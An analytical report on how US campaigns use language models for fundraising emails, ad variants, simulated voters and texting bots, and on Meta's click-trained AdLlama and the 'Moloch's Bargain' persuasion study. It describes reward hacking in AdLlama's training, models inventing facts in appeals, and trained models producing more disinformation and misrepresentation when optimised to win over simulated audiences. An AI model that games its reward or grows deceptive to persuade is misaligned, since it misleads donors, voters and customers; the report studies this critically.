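In 2012 the Obama campaign had about 20 email writers and tested up to 18 variants at a time on its own supporters. A language model can write drafts, produce hundreds of versions of them, simulate supporters in tests and answer people who reply. By the November 2026 midterms, US campaigns or the firms they hire were using models for all of these tasks. Most figures on how well this works come from the companies that sell the tools or the groups that use them.

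### How many consultants use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants' March survey of 213 of its members, found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily use was 64% among Republicans and 49% among Democrats. The survey reached fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so this gap is only just larger than chance would explain, but the 2025 survey found almost the same gap.

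Daily use is a loose measure, since it includes people who use AI to edit one email a day. In 2026, only 20% of the consultants named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals among the most valuable uses of AI, down from 26% in 2025 and well behind internal documents, research summaries and brainstorming. The drop could be due to chance, or to a change in the sample, since the share of fundraisers fell from 18% to 11%.

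Spending records give a lower count. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis that found 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer, spending about $9,700. Consultants told the Post that these reports understate how many candidates use such tools. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around saying" they do.

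Campaigns used AI much less in the previous election, in 2024. Mike Nellis, a Democratic fundraiser, sells an AI writing tool and so had an incentive to play up AI's importance, but in Campaigns & Elections' *Why This Wasn't an AI Election for Campaigns* he rated its overall impact that year a "two or a three out of 10". Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, interviewed 20 consultants, vendors and others in late 2024 and also heard that political use was at an early stage.

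### Drafting: time saved and money raised

Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, was one of the first groups to compare fundraising emails written with and without AI. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) describes two rounds of tests in 2023. On 26 July, the group tested an email written by people against one written with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, across 16 campaigns. Between 25 September and 7 November, it did the same with ChatGPT for 25 emails from four candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates. A person always reviewed and edited the AI-assisted version.

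By the group's own figures, emails written with Bard raised 3.5 times as many dollars per hour of work, and emails written with ChatGPT raised 4.4 times as many. Subramanian (2024) gives a slightly different account in *After being outmaneuvered by Trump on social media in 2016*, with 14 campaigns and a three- to fourfold gain.

Dollars per hour combines two quantities that matter for different reasons:

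ratio of dollars per hour = (AI donations ÷ human donations) × (human hours ÷ AI hours)

Suppose a person takes four hours to write an email that raises $400. An AI-assisted version that also raises $400 but takes 55 minutes raises about 4.4 times as much per hour of work. The reported result would be the same if the AI-assisted version took 44 minutes and raised only $320, even though that email is worse at raising money. (These numbers are invented.) Axios gives no figure for donations per email, so the trial is evidence of faster writing but weak evidence of whether donors preferred the result.

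The trial was probably too small to settle that anyway. According to Tech for Campaigns' *2023 QUICK impact report* (2023), the group sent about 1,170 emails that year and raised about $410,000, or $350 per email. Campaigns & Elections' *AI's Power For '24 Mayhem Might Just Be In Text, Not Video* (2023) puts the total at $500,000. If the 25 ChatGPT trial emails were typical, they raised around $10,000. At $30 a gift, that is about 170 gifts for each version, few enough that a gap of a fifth between the versions could be due to chance.

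The time savings also look smaller outside the trial. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* cites the group's claim that AI cut the time spent drafting fundraising appeals in 2024 by one-third. If donations stayed the same, that would raise dollars per hour by a factor of 1.5, far below the trial's 4.4. Staff may not have used AI for every email in 2024, or the trial may have covered the messages that were easiest to automate.

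Joe Biden's 2024 campaign also compared fundraising emails generated with AI to those written by people. An unnamed official told Subramanian that the AI emails were sometimes more effective. That is a weak claim, because AI emails would win about half the time if the two kinds were equally good.

In *How AI Helped Local Newsrooms Save Time and Drive Results* (2025), the company BlueLena reported that AI-drafted appeals for local news publishers took three hours per publisher instead of the usual 13 for a custom campaign. It also reported a gain in donations, with the share of people who responded 62.5% higher than a year earlier. But the earlier appeals were generic templates, while the new ones drew on each newsroom's mission and past reporting, so custom appeals written entirely by people might have done just as well. People may also have been more willing to give that year.

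Stronger evidence comes from three experiments that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran with an online wine retailer. Customers received marketing emails written by people, emails written by a language model, emails written by a model and edited by a person, or no email. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, every kind of email earned far more than no email, and the profits from human and AI versions were generally indistinguishable. The AI emails had higher net profits because they cost much less to write.

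Two of the wine experiments used a model trained on the company's best-performing emails from the previous five years, and the third used Claude with a simple prompt. Training on past winners automates what campaign writers do when they imitate the last successful email. The trained model's emails produced about the same sales as the human team's. Wine buyers, unlike donors, get something they can judge for themselves, but the result fits the political trials, where the clear gain was in staff time.

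### Quiller and the cost of one more email

Nellis launched his tool, Quiller, in 2023. It drafts, analyzes and automates fundraising emails for Democrats, and Adam Schiff used it in his campaign for the Senate. In its entry for the Shorty Awards, a marketing prize, the company claimed that Quiller could produce a draft in under 20 seconds. Nellis said, without giving figures, that clients had saved "an incredible amount of time" and raised a lot of money. He also said that some local officials could not have run an email program without it.

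That last claim matters for the shared pool of donors, because cheap drafting adds senders who previously could not afford the staff.

Grassroots Analytics, a Washington firm, bought Quiller in 2025. Its executives told Campaigns & Elections in *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?* (2025) that AI would let campaigns send fewer and more personal appeals, which one described as "sending less to raise more". A group could do this by learning which supporters are likely to respond and writing only to them. The executives offered no results, and the plan goes against the sender's short-term interest. If an extra email costs almost nothing to write, a single donation covers the cost.

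Models also make factual mistakes. Fiona Cahill, a Democratic fundraiser, told Campaigns & Elections in *Don't Worry Donors, Fundraising Email Remains a Human Pursuit* that AI "sometimes makes things up that didn't happen". An editor who knows the campaign will catch many of these inventions. But if one gets through and raises more money, an A/B test will favor it as it would a deliberate lie.

### Hundreds of variants

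Push Digital Group, a Republican marketing firm, announced in 2025 that it would build AI into every part of its work. Schneier on Security reports that the firm uses AI to automatically create hundreds of ad variants for its clients. In Campaigns & Elections' *The Republican Digital Firm Making a Big Bet on AI* (2025), the firm's managing partner, Phil Vangelakos, said its software could already launch landing pages, the web pages that ads link to. He expected it to launch new ones almost instantly alongside new ads. He also said that lower costs had let the firm take on candidates for minor offices. He gave no figures for clicks or donations. On the Democratic side, BattlegroundAI promised "hundreds of ads in minutes", according to Futurism's *Missing the Mark*.

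It is less clear how Trump's 2024 campaign used AI. ABC News' *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads* reported that companies linked to Parscale, who ran Trump's digital advertising in 2016, received more than $2.2 million from Trump's campaign, the national party and related committees. Parscale said his firm's AI could help generate customized emails. But a Trump spokesman told Subramanian that the campaign used no tools from an AI company, only "proprietary algorithmic tools" that helped deliver emails. The payments may have been for other services.

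Adding variants to a test of a given size doesn't necessarily improve it, because each variant goes to fewer people. The table shows how many people would receive each variant if two test groups were divided equally. The first group has 3 million people, the size of Obama's in 2012, and the second is a hypothetical group for a smaller campaign.

| Variants | Recipients of each, from 3 million | Recipients of each, from 50,000 |
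|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500,000 | 25,000 |
| 18 | 167,000 | 2,800 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 100 |

Detecting a modest rise in donations requires sending each email variant to 37,000 people. The Obama campaign could have tested about 80 variants at that size, but the smaller campaign could not have tested even two. If a campaign sent 500 variants to 100 people each, a typical variant would draw two donors, and the top variant would win mostly by chance.

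So most campaigns can now write more messages than they have people to test them on. Online advertising eases this shortage because a platform can show ads to millions of strangers and shift toward the versions that get clicks. This is how Meta was able to train a model on clicks. Campaigns can also test messages on software instead of people.

### Testing on simulated voters

A simulated audience is a set of language models that play voters and react to a message. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republican strategists use one from the company Aaru. It fills a simulated district with AI agents, which strategists can poll about a candidate or an issue. It can also predict how voters will respond to an ad before anyone pays to run it. Strategists also load polls and news stories into a second platform, MiroFish, and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would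 affect voters.

The Axios report's evidence that Aaru is accurate comes from Republicans who have used it. They said it did a good job of working out what an area's voters look like, and that it was much faster and cheaper than polling. Census and voter records already contain much of that information, so getting the mix of voters right is easier than predicting which of two emails will raise more money. Fundraisers need that prediction, and it depends on the few percent of recipients who donate. A simulation could match a district's age and party balance perfectly and still rank the emails in the wrong order.

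It could also be wrong quite often and still be useful, because it can score so many variants. Suppose that the variants' true fundraising results follow a bell curve, and that a test's scores have correlation *r* with those results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. If the campaign sends the variant with the highest score, then on average

advantage over a typical variant = *r* × *m*(*n*)

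where *m*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.82 for 18 variants and 3.24 for 1,000. A real test of 18 variants with a correlation of 0.5 gives an advantage of 0.91 standard deviations. A simulation that scores 1,000 variants matches it with a correlation of only 0.28, since 0.28 × 3.24 is also 0.91. This assumes that the 1,000 variants differ as much as the 18 did, which may be optimistic if one model wrote them all.

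A simulation that scores many variants also selects more strongly for whatever scores well. In the earlier toy example, even the noisy test, with a correlation of 0.5, picked misleading variants more often when it had more variants to choose from. Tests on simulated voters would have the same effect if misleading messages moved them as much as they move real voters, but simulated voters might be harder or easier to fool.

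Errors in a simulation are also harder to reduce than chance variation in a real test. Sending an email to more people reduces the effect of chance, but polling more simulated voters does not help if the model behind them all overestimates how much people like a certain style. The highest-scoring variant will then tend to be one that benefits from the error.

Campaigns could check this cheaply by using the simulation to score old variants and comparing the scores with the donations those variants raised. Goff's table of Obama emails could be a small public test, though a model's training data may include the fact that "I will be outspent" won. Unpublished results would make a better test.

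### Conversations by text

AI texting services continue the exchange when someone answers, while an email or an ad gets one chance to persuade. In July 2026, NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. Convos, one such company, advises campaigns to have the bot introduce itself in a sentence and ask a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, said the bot replies within 30 seconds in any language. The company worked with 10 campaigns in its first year, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that by July.

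Marty Santalucia, a partner at a competitor, Vector Political, said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 people. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. The two sets of figures are consistent if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

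None of these figures measures votes or donations, and a reply might be a question about taxes or a demand to be left alone. The figures also lack a comparison with human volunteers sending the same opening text. That comparison would show how much the AI adds beyond being able to answer everyone at once.

By late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns trying the method, including some reluctant ones. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters, a decision he said was probably his campaign's most complicated. The bots record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds, which early research suggests they can do.

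For fundraising, the records of these conversations may be more valuable than the replies. A campaign that knows a supporter is worried about losing health insurance can mention it in the next appeal. NPR reports that campaigns already use the answers to shape later messages, though it does not describe anyone using them to ask for money. Universities have gone further. At Illinois Tech, an AI fundraiser named Scarlet talks with possible major donors before passing them to human staff, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?*

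Santalucia told NPR that some people talk to his firm's agent "for hours". He offered this as a sign of success, but it could also be a warning sign. Some of the elderly donors in CNN's investigation already mistook mass messages for personal ones, and a bot that sounds like the candidate and responds to what they say would make that mistake much easier. North Dakota and California require campaigns to identify such a bot in the first message, but a donor with dementia may not remember that disclosure.

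Some of the sharpest criticism comes from rival texting companies. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, worried that people could lead a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men sell texting without AI conversations, so they have a commercial reason to object, but the risk Rifkin describes is real. Jessica Alter, who co-founded Tech for Campaigns and generally wants Democrats to use more AI, objected instead that overuse had already ruined political texting and that AI was not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

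### Who chooses the next round

A campaign could connect these steps into a loop in which a model writes variants, tests them, analyzes the results and writes the next set. A guide from the Center for Digital Action, a European group, describes a process fairly close to this. Campaigners upload their past results, have AI look for patterns and propose new A/B tests, run the tests, and feed the results back. The campaigners still decide which tests are worth running.

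None of the accounts above describes a political campaign in which a model, rather than a person, chose the next round of fundraising variants. Consultants are only beginning to use software that could do this. In AAPC's 2026 survey, 13% of respondents actively used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and another 26% had experimented with them.

Charities have let AI make some smaller decisions, such as how large an increase to suggest to a regular donor. Fundraise Up's *AI-selected upgrade amounts in donor emails* reports a trial with about 415,000 people who already gave regularly. The company's existing model chose the suggested increases for half of them, and a new AI model chose them for the other half. After 64 days there was no significant difference in how many people increased their donations. Fundraise Up sells this software, and the result doesn't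 help its sales, so it is easier to believe than most vendors' figures.

*AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* describes another charity experiment, in which a group of models had more freedom and ran their own fundraiser. They collected $1,984 in 240 hours, about $8 an hour. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started writing thank-you emails to donors because these are known to increase later gifts. Human moderators had to steer the agents away from unproductive work, such as making endless progress trackers. Those models are long out of date, and current ones need much less help with this kind of work.

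Tech for Campaigns is now paying for more experiments. It hoped to fund around 20 in 2026, at $50,000 to $150,000 each, and share the results widely among Democrats, according to a Politico story reposted in Viral Trends Report's *A tech group is launching a new effort* (2026). On the program's page, *The Lab*, the group promises the results to "trusted partners and donors", so outsiders may learn little about which uses of AI raised money and which failed.

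### The limits campaigns set for themselves

Biden's 2024 campaign had some of the clearest rules. Subramanian reports that it barred staff from using AI to mislead voters, spread disinformation or deliberately manipulate images. A staff member had to review AI-generated text before it went into ads, social media posts or similar copy. Taken literally, the first rule would prohibit using a model to invent a donation deadline, but not to find the true statement most likely to frighten readers.

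Staff review works best when there are few messages to check. Reading 500 variants at one minute each takes more than eight hours, and checking their facts takes longer. A campaign that adopted AI to save time will be tempted to check only a sample, or only the winner. Checking the winner is better than nothing, but by then the campaign has already sent the other variants to real people.

A reviewer can also reject copy for reasons that no test would detect. Gizmodo's *Republican Plan to Use AI in 2026* describes a training session where a Republican instructor asked a chatbot to make a message shorter and more "edgy". The chatbot produced a line about coming to "dominate, innovate, and conquer". He turned it down, telling the audience that Trump could say that but maybe not everybody could.

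The Democratic National Committee has banned its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini, which an official told Axios works well with the committee's existing software. The rule does not restrict what fundraising messages can say.

In 2024 OpenAI banned the use of its tools for campaigning, a decision Alter called disappointing. The Washington Post analysis found the enforcement inconsistent. In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a candidate, but refused the same request weeks later. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, then declined to do so later that day. In AAPC's survey, 74% of consultants used ChatGPT, although OpenAI's rules allow much of their internal work.

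Few consultants see automated testing itself as a problem. When AAPC asked about a campaign that uses machine learning to find the ads that are most persuasive or raise the most money, 80% called this ethical and 7% unethical. But 91% objected to undisclosed AI-generated testimonials from fictional voters. AAPC did not specify in the testing question whether the winning ads were true.

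## Meta's advertising model trained on clicks

When a campaign tests a fundraising email, it sends out the winner and sets the other versions aside. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has instead used test results to train the language model that writes the next ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained this model, AdLlama, and report a ten-week trial of it. They all work or used to work for Meta, and outsiders lack the data to repeat the study.

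AdLlama writes commercial ads, and Meta barred political advertisers from its AI writing tools in 2023. But the method needs only a record of which messages got more responses, and campaigns and their vendors also have these records.

### The tool and its first models

Advertisers create Facebook ads in a program called Ads Manager. Since November 2023, its Text Generation feature has suggested variations on the text an advertiser types in. The advertiser can accept the suggestions, edit them, ask for more or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of one ad. Meta's software then favors the versions that perform best.

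For the first models behind the feature, Meta trained a small version of Llama 2 to imitate improved rewrites of ads. A larger Llama model wrote these rewrites, following instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". For a second version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. A model trained this way learns to write ads like its examples, whether or not people would click on them.

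### Learning a score from pairs of ads

To bring clicks into the training, Jiang and colleagues first built a reward model, which predicts how well a piece of text will do. Their data came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several human-written texts for the same ad. The versions shared an image, title and target audience, and differed only in the main text. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each and arranged them into about 7 million pairs. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one.

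These pairs are not quite controlled experiments. Meta's software was already showing the stronger versions more often, so different kinds of people may have seen the two texts in a pair.

The reward model gives each text a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that text A gets the higher click-through rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as likely as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

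On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than chance. Part of the reason is noise in the data. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will come out ahead only about 70% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would be marked wrong on about 30% of such pairs.

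As with simulated voters, a weak judge can still be useful if it scores enough drafts. If scores and results both follow bell curves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts then gives an average advantage of 0.71 standard deviations, not far below the 0.91 from the noisy real test of 18 variants.

### The training objective

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. The model rewrites an ad, the reward model scores the result, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the writing model slightly toward whatever scored well. Over many repetitions, the algorithm tries to maximize the average of

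*r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(new model, original model) − α length(*y*)

- ***r*(*x*, *y*)** is the reward model's score for *y*, the variation that the model wrote from the advertiser's text *x*. The starting texts came from about 5.5 million human-written examples.
- **KL** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's writing has drifted from that of the original, here the second imitation model. It is the average, over texts the new model writes, of log(new model's probability of writing the text ÷ original model's probability). A text that the new model writes four times as often as the original did contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The number β sets how heavily drifting counts against the score.
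- **length(*y*)** is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the variation. The researchers added this penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long, and α sets its size.

The penalty for drifting exists because the reward model is reliable only on text like the ads it learned from. It misjudges unfamiliar text, and a writing model rewarded for high scores will learn to produce text that the reward model overrates. This happened to AdLlama to some extent despite the penalty. Its scores kept rising, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a problem known as overoptimization or reward hacking.

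The researchers dealt with this by using a copy of the model saved before the text got worse. They chose the copy using a second reward model, trained on different data, and by having people compare a small number of ads. That should work well against gibberish, but it is less suited to catching fluent exaggeration, because the second reward model also learned from clicks, and Jiang and colleagues do not describe what they asked the people to judge.

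### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The trial counted only ads meant to get an immediate response, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a donation, and only in Facebook's mobile feed.

| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
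| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Variations created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| Number of ads created | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Number of views | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The headline result is a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.7% to 13%. The unadjusted gain was 13%, so the researchers chose the more cautious estimate as their headline.

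The effect on ads that AdLlama wrote could be larger than 6.7%, because the trial counted all of an advertiser's ads, including those that used none of the model's suggestions. In the months before the trial, only about 26% of these advertisers had created an ad with the tool's text.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions better. This gave Meta's software more versions to choose from in the AdLlama group, and choosing the best of a larger set raises the click-through rate even if the average text is no better. The distinction between this effect and better writing hardly matters to an advertiser. But the researchers did not separate the two, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better writing.

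### Clicks in place of purchases

Most advertisers want sales, but purchases were too sparse to use, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. They call the click-through rate a proxy for the share of views that lead to a purchase. Suppose that one click in 50 leads to a sale. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate gets 60 clicks but only about one sale, far too few to tell which of two texts sells better. Obama's team could base its decisions on donations because its samples were far larger.

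Training on clicks also rewards clickbait, which can attract people who leave once they learn what the ad is about. The trial's reported results did not include sales, so it is unknown whether the extra clicks were worth as much to advertisers as the ones they already had.

### Choosing a message and training a writer

An A/B test picks one message for one list. The staff can apply what they learn to the next email only if they remember it and can work out why the message won. Another campaign that wanted to benefit from "I will be outspent" had to copy it.

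Training on millions of comparisons shapes everything the model writes afterwards, for every advertiser who uses it. A bookstore that has never run a test gets suggestions shaped by other companies' tests. Jiang and colleagues present this as a benefit to small businesses without marketing staff, and it probably is. But if training gives the model a bad tendency, it affects thousands of advertisers at once. That tendency is also harder to notice than a problem in a winning email, which anyone can read and object to. A trained model's tendencies are spread across billions of numbers and show up only as slight changes in how often it writes one thing or another.

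The toy example of misleading variants shows how much this could matter. One draft in ten was misleading, and misleading drafts scored one standard deviation higher on average. Suppose that the reward model predicts these scores perfectly, and leave out the length penalty. The model that best satisfies the training objective then writes each text with a probability proportional to

(original model's probability of writing it) × e^(*r*/β)

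so the share of its drafts that are misleading becomes

0.1 e^(1/β) / (0.9 + 0.1 e^(1/β))

With a strong penalty for drifting, β = 2, the share rises from 10% to 15%. With β = 1 it is 23%, and with β = 0.5 it is 45%. These are the drafts, before anyone has tested them. Testing 18 drafts from the last model and keeping the best would produce a misleading winner 84% of the time, compared with 35% for the original writer. Facebook's system combines the two steps in the same way, since the trained model writes the versions and the delivery software then favors the ones that do best. As before, the share stays at 10% if misleading drafts have no advantage. (Jiang and colleagues do not report the β they used, and it would mean little outside their own scoring scale.)

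Unlike campaigns that keep testing their messages, AdLlama learned only once, from old ads. A phrase that worked in those ads may have stopped working since, as yellow highlighting did in Obama's emails. The researchers suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into its training, so that it could follow trends and even discover new ones. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model learns from live tests of its ads, with the goal of beating the click-through rate of human-written text. Researchers were already using predicted click-through rates as a reward for ad-writing software in 2019, according to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023).

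A single campaign would struggle to copy Meta's approach at the same scale. An Obama-style test of 18 variants yields 153 pairs, so collecting 7 million pairs at one test a day would take about 125 years. A useful model may need far fewer pairs, but a donation platform or a consulting firm with hundreds of clients is still much better placed to train one than any candidate. It could then use what the model learned from each client's donors in messages for all its other clients.

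### No measure of honesty

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of accuracy, complaints or deception in the paper or its supplement. The closest they come is to note, without giving figures, that in the data for the imitation models, rewrites by the larger Llama model had more hallucinations (invented details) than rewrites by people. They discuss other qualities that a model trained on clicks might neglect, including creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness.

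The trial therefore does not show whether AdLlama became more misleading than the imitation model. It could have, because its reward model, like the Obama campaign's tests, includes no check for accuracy. But AdLlama starts from text that the advertiser wrote, and the advertiser has to select each variation before it runs. Advertisers have a reason to reject false claims they may have to answer for, but also a reason to let flattering ones through if they want more customers.

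Rewriting an ad can add a claim that no one intended. In Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for software developers, the sample ad reads "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". One suggested variation adds the claim of an "unbeatable price", and another adds that the televisions are "high-quality". This is ordinary sales talk, and the guide does not identify the model that wrote it, so it is not evidence about training on clicks. In a fundraising message, a similar change could turn "donate this week" into "last chance to donate".

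Meta could have cheaply checked whether training on clicks made its model add claims to ads. It had both models in 2024 and could have had each rewrite the same 1,000 ads. People who did not know which model wrote which version could then have counted the claims that were not in the original. Researchers have since measured deception directly in models trained to win over simulated customers and voters.

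### What Meta has released since

Meta has kept the feature and added to it. *Meta introduces improved gen-AI tools for advertisers* (afaqs!) reported plans to move it to the newer Llama 3 and have it pick up a brand's voice from earlier campaigns. Jon Loomer's *Tailor Text Variations to Personas* says the AI can now also tailor variations to "personas", types of customer that Meta derives from the advertiser's account and ads. Social Media Today reported that advertisers can list words they want the AI to avoid. That helps a company protect its style, but the AI can still make false claims without using those words.

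In June 2026, Meta announced a tool that comes closer to a full loop. It shows advertisers which of their ads are working, generates new ones based on those, and tests them. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Only selected advertisers had access at first. PPC Land (2026) adds that the ordinary text feature now also draws on past ad performance, and that more than 8 million advertisers use at least one of Meta's generative tools.

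"Draws on past performance" could mean that Meta retrains its models on new results, or that it shows an existing model the advertiser's best ads and asks for more like them. In the second case, one advertiser's results would not affect the text written for others. Meta does not appear to have published which it does, or whether AdLlama or a successor now writes the text. In November 2025, a talk at QCon San Francisco discussed using AdLlama's training method in Facebook's ad text system.

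Under Meta's developer guide, advertisers are responsible for previewing AI-generated ads, and Meta does not guarantee that the text is accurate. But PPC Land reports that Meta enrolled the retailer REI in an AI image tool without REI's knowledge, and that a distorted picture of a bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week. Smaller retailers can also miss errors, such as a false phrase in one of five versions of an ad's text.

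### Whether political advertisers may use it

On 6 November 2023, Meta disclosed in its help center that political campaigns could not use its new generative AI ad tools (BusinessLIVE, *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools*, 2023). The ban also covered ads for housing, jobs, credit, health and finance, according to *Meta scrambles to stop political advertisers* (Meyer, 2023). Meta later offered the tools to more advertisers but still excluded political ones (EMARKETER, *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools—and removing disclosures*).

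It is unclear whether the ban still applies. Meta (2026) set out its approach to the midterms without mentioning the ban, and Meta's current policy, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, does not address the company's own writing tools. There is no public sign that Meta has lifted the ban, and no evidence that AdLlama has written a political fundraising ad.

Political ads may still have helped to train the tool, since the ban restricted only who could use it. Jiang and colleagues selected their 7 million pairs by language, length and number of views, and do not mention removing political ads.

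The ban also doesn't keep AI-written text out of political ads on Facebook. A campaign can generate versions with another company's model, upload them and let Meta's software find the ones that get the most response. It doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the words. Meta's disclosure rule for political ads covers realistic images, video and audio made with other companies' AI tools, and the automatic labels described in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) were designed for images and video. Meta blocks new political ads in the final week of a US election campaign, because there may not be time to contest new claims, but versions that at least one person has already seen can keep running.

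## Language models trained to win over simulated people

Meta's researchers did not report whether training on clicks made AdLlama's ads less honest. Three other teams have trained models to win over an audience and then counted the false or manipulative messages. All three used small models and simulated audiences, which react instantly and cost very little. None of them worked with fundraising messages, but the researchers could read every message and knew the facts behind most of them. Outsiders rarely have that much information about a campaign's emails.

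### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the audience of 20 characters. Their descriptions came from a dataset that includes film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages. Each character commented on both and had to choose one.

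El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the message that most characters chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. The second, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, which may help it learn why a message won.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the choices. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% on the social media task and Llama won 54.9% on the election task. Qwen barely improved on the sales task, winning 50.5% at best.

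To look for harm, El and Zou had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. The table gives the share of messages it flagged:

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
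| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell, although Llama still produced more of it after training than Qwen did.

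Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's social media disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and this is the only increase clearly larger than chance would explain. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is three or four more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o's answers varied by more than that when it checked the untrained model's pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of them. The consistent direction of the results is still some evidence of an effect, but the 18 findings are not independent because the two training methods share a baseline.

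### What the abstract's figures combine

The abstract pairs each gain with a harm. The results tables show that two of the three pairs mix different models or training methods:

| Gain and harm in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm from the version that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales up 6.3%, deceptive marketing up 14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | Deceptive marketing up 5.7% |
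| Vote share up 4.9%, disinformation up 22.3%, populism up 12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Disinformation up 26.2%, populism up 8.5% |
| Engagement up 7.5%, disinformation up 188.6%, harmful encouragement up 16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | The same |

Correct pairing weakens the sales result considerably and changes the election result in both directions. The gains and harms are also measured on different scales. The "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of choices instead of 50%, while the 14.0% is a relative increase in a harm that was rare to begin with.

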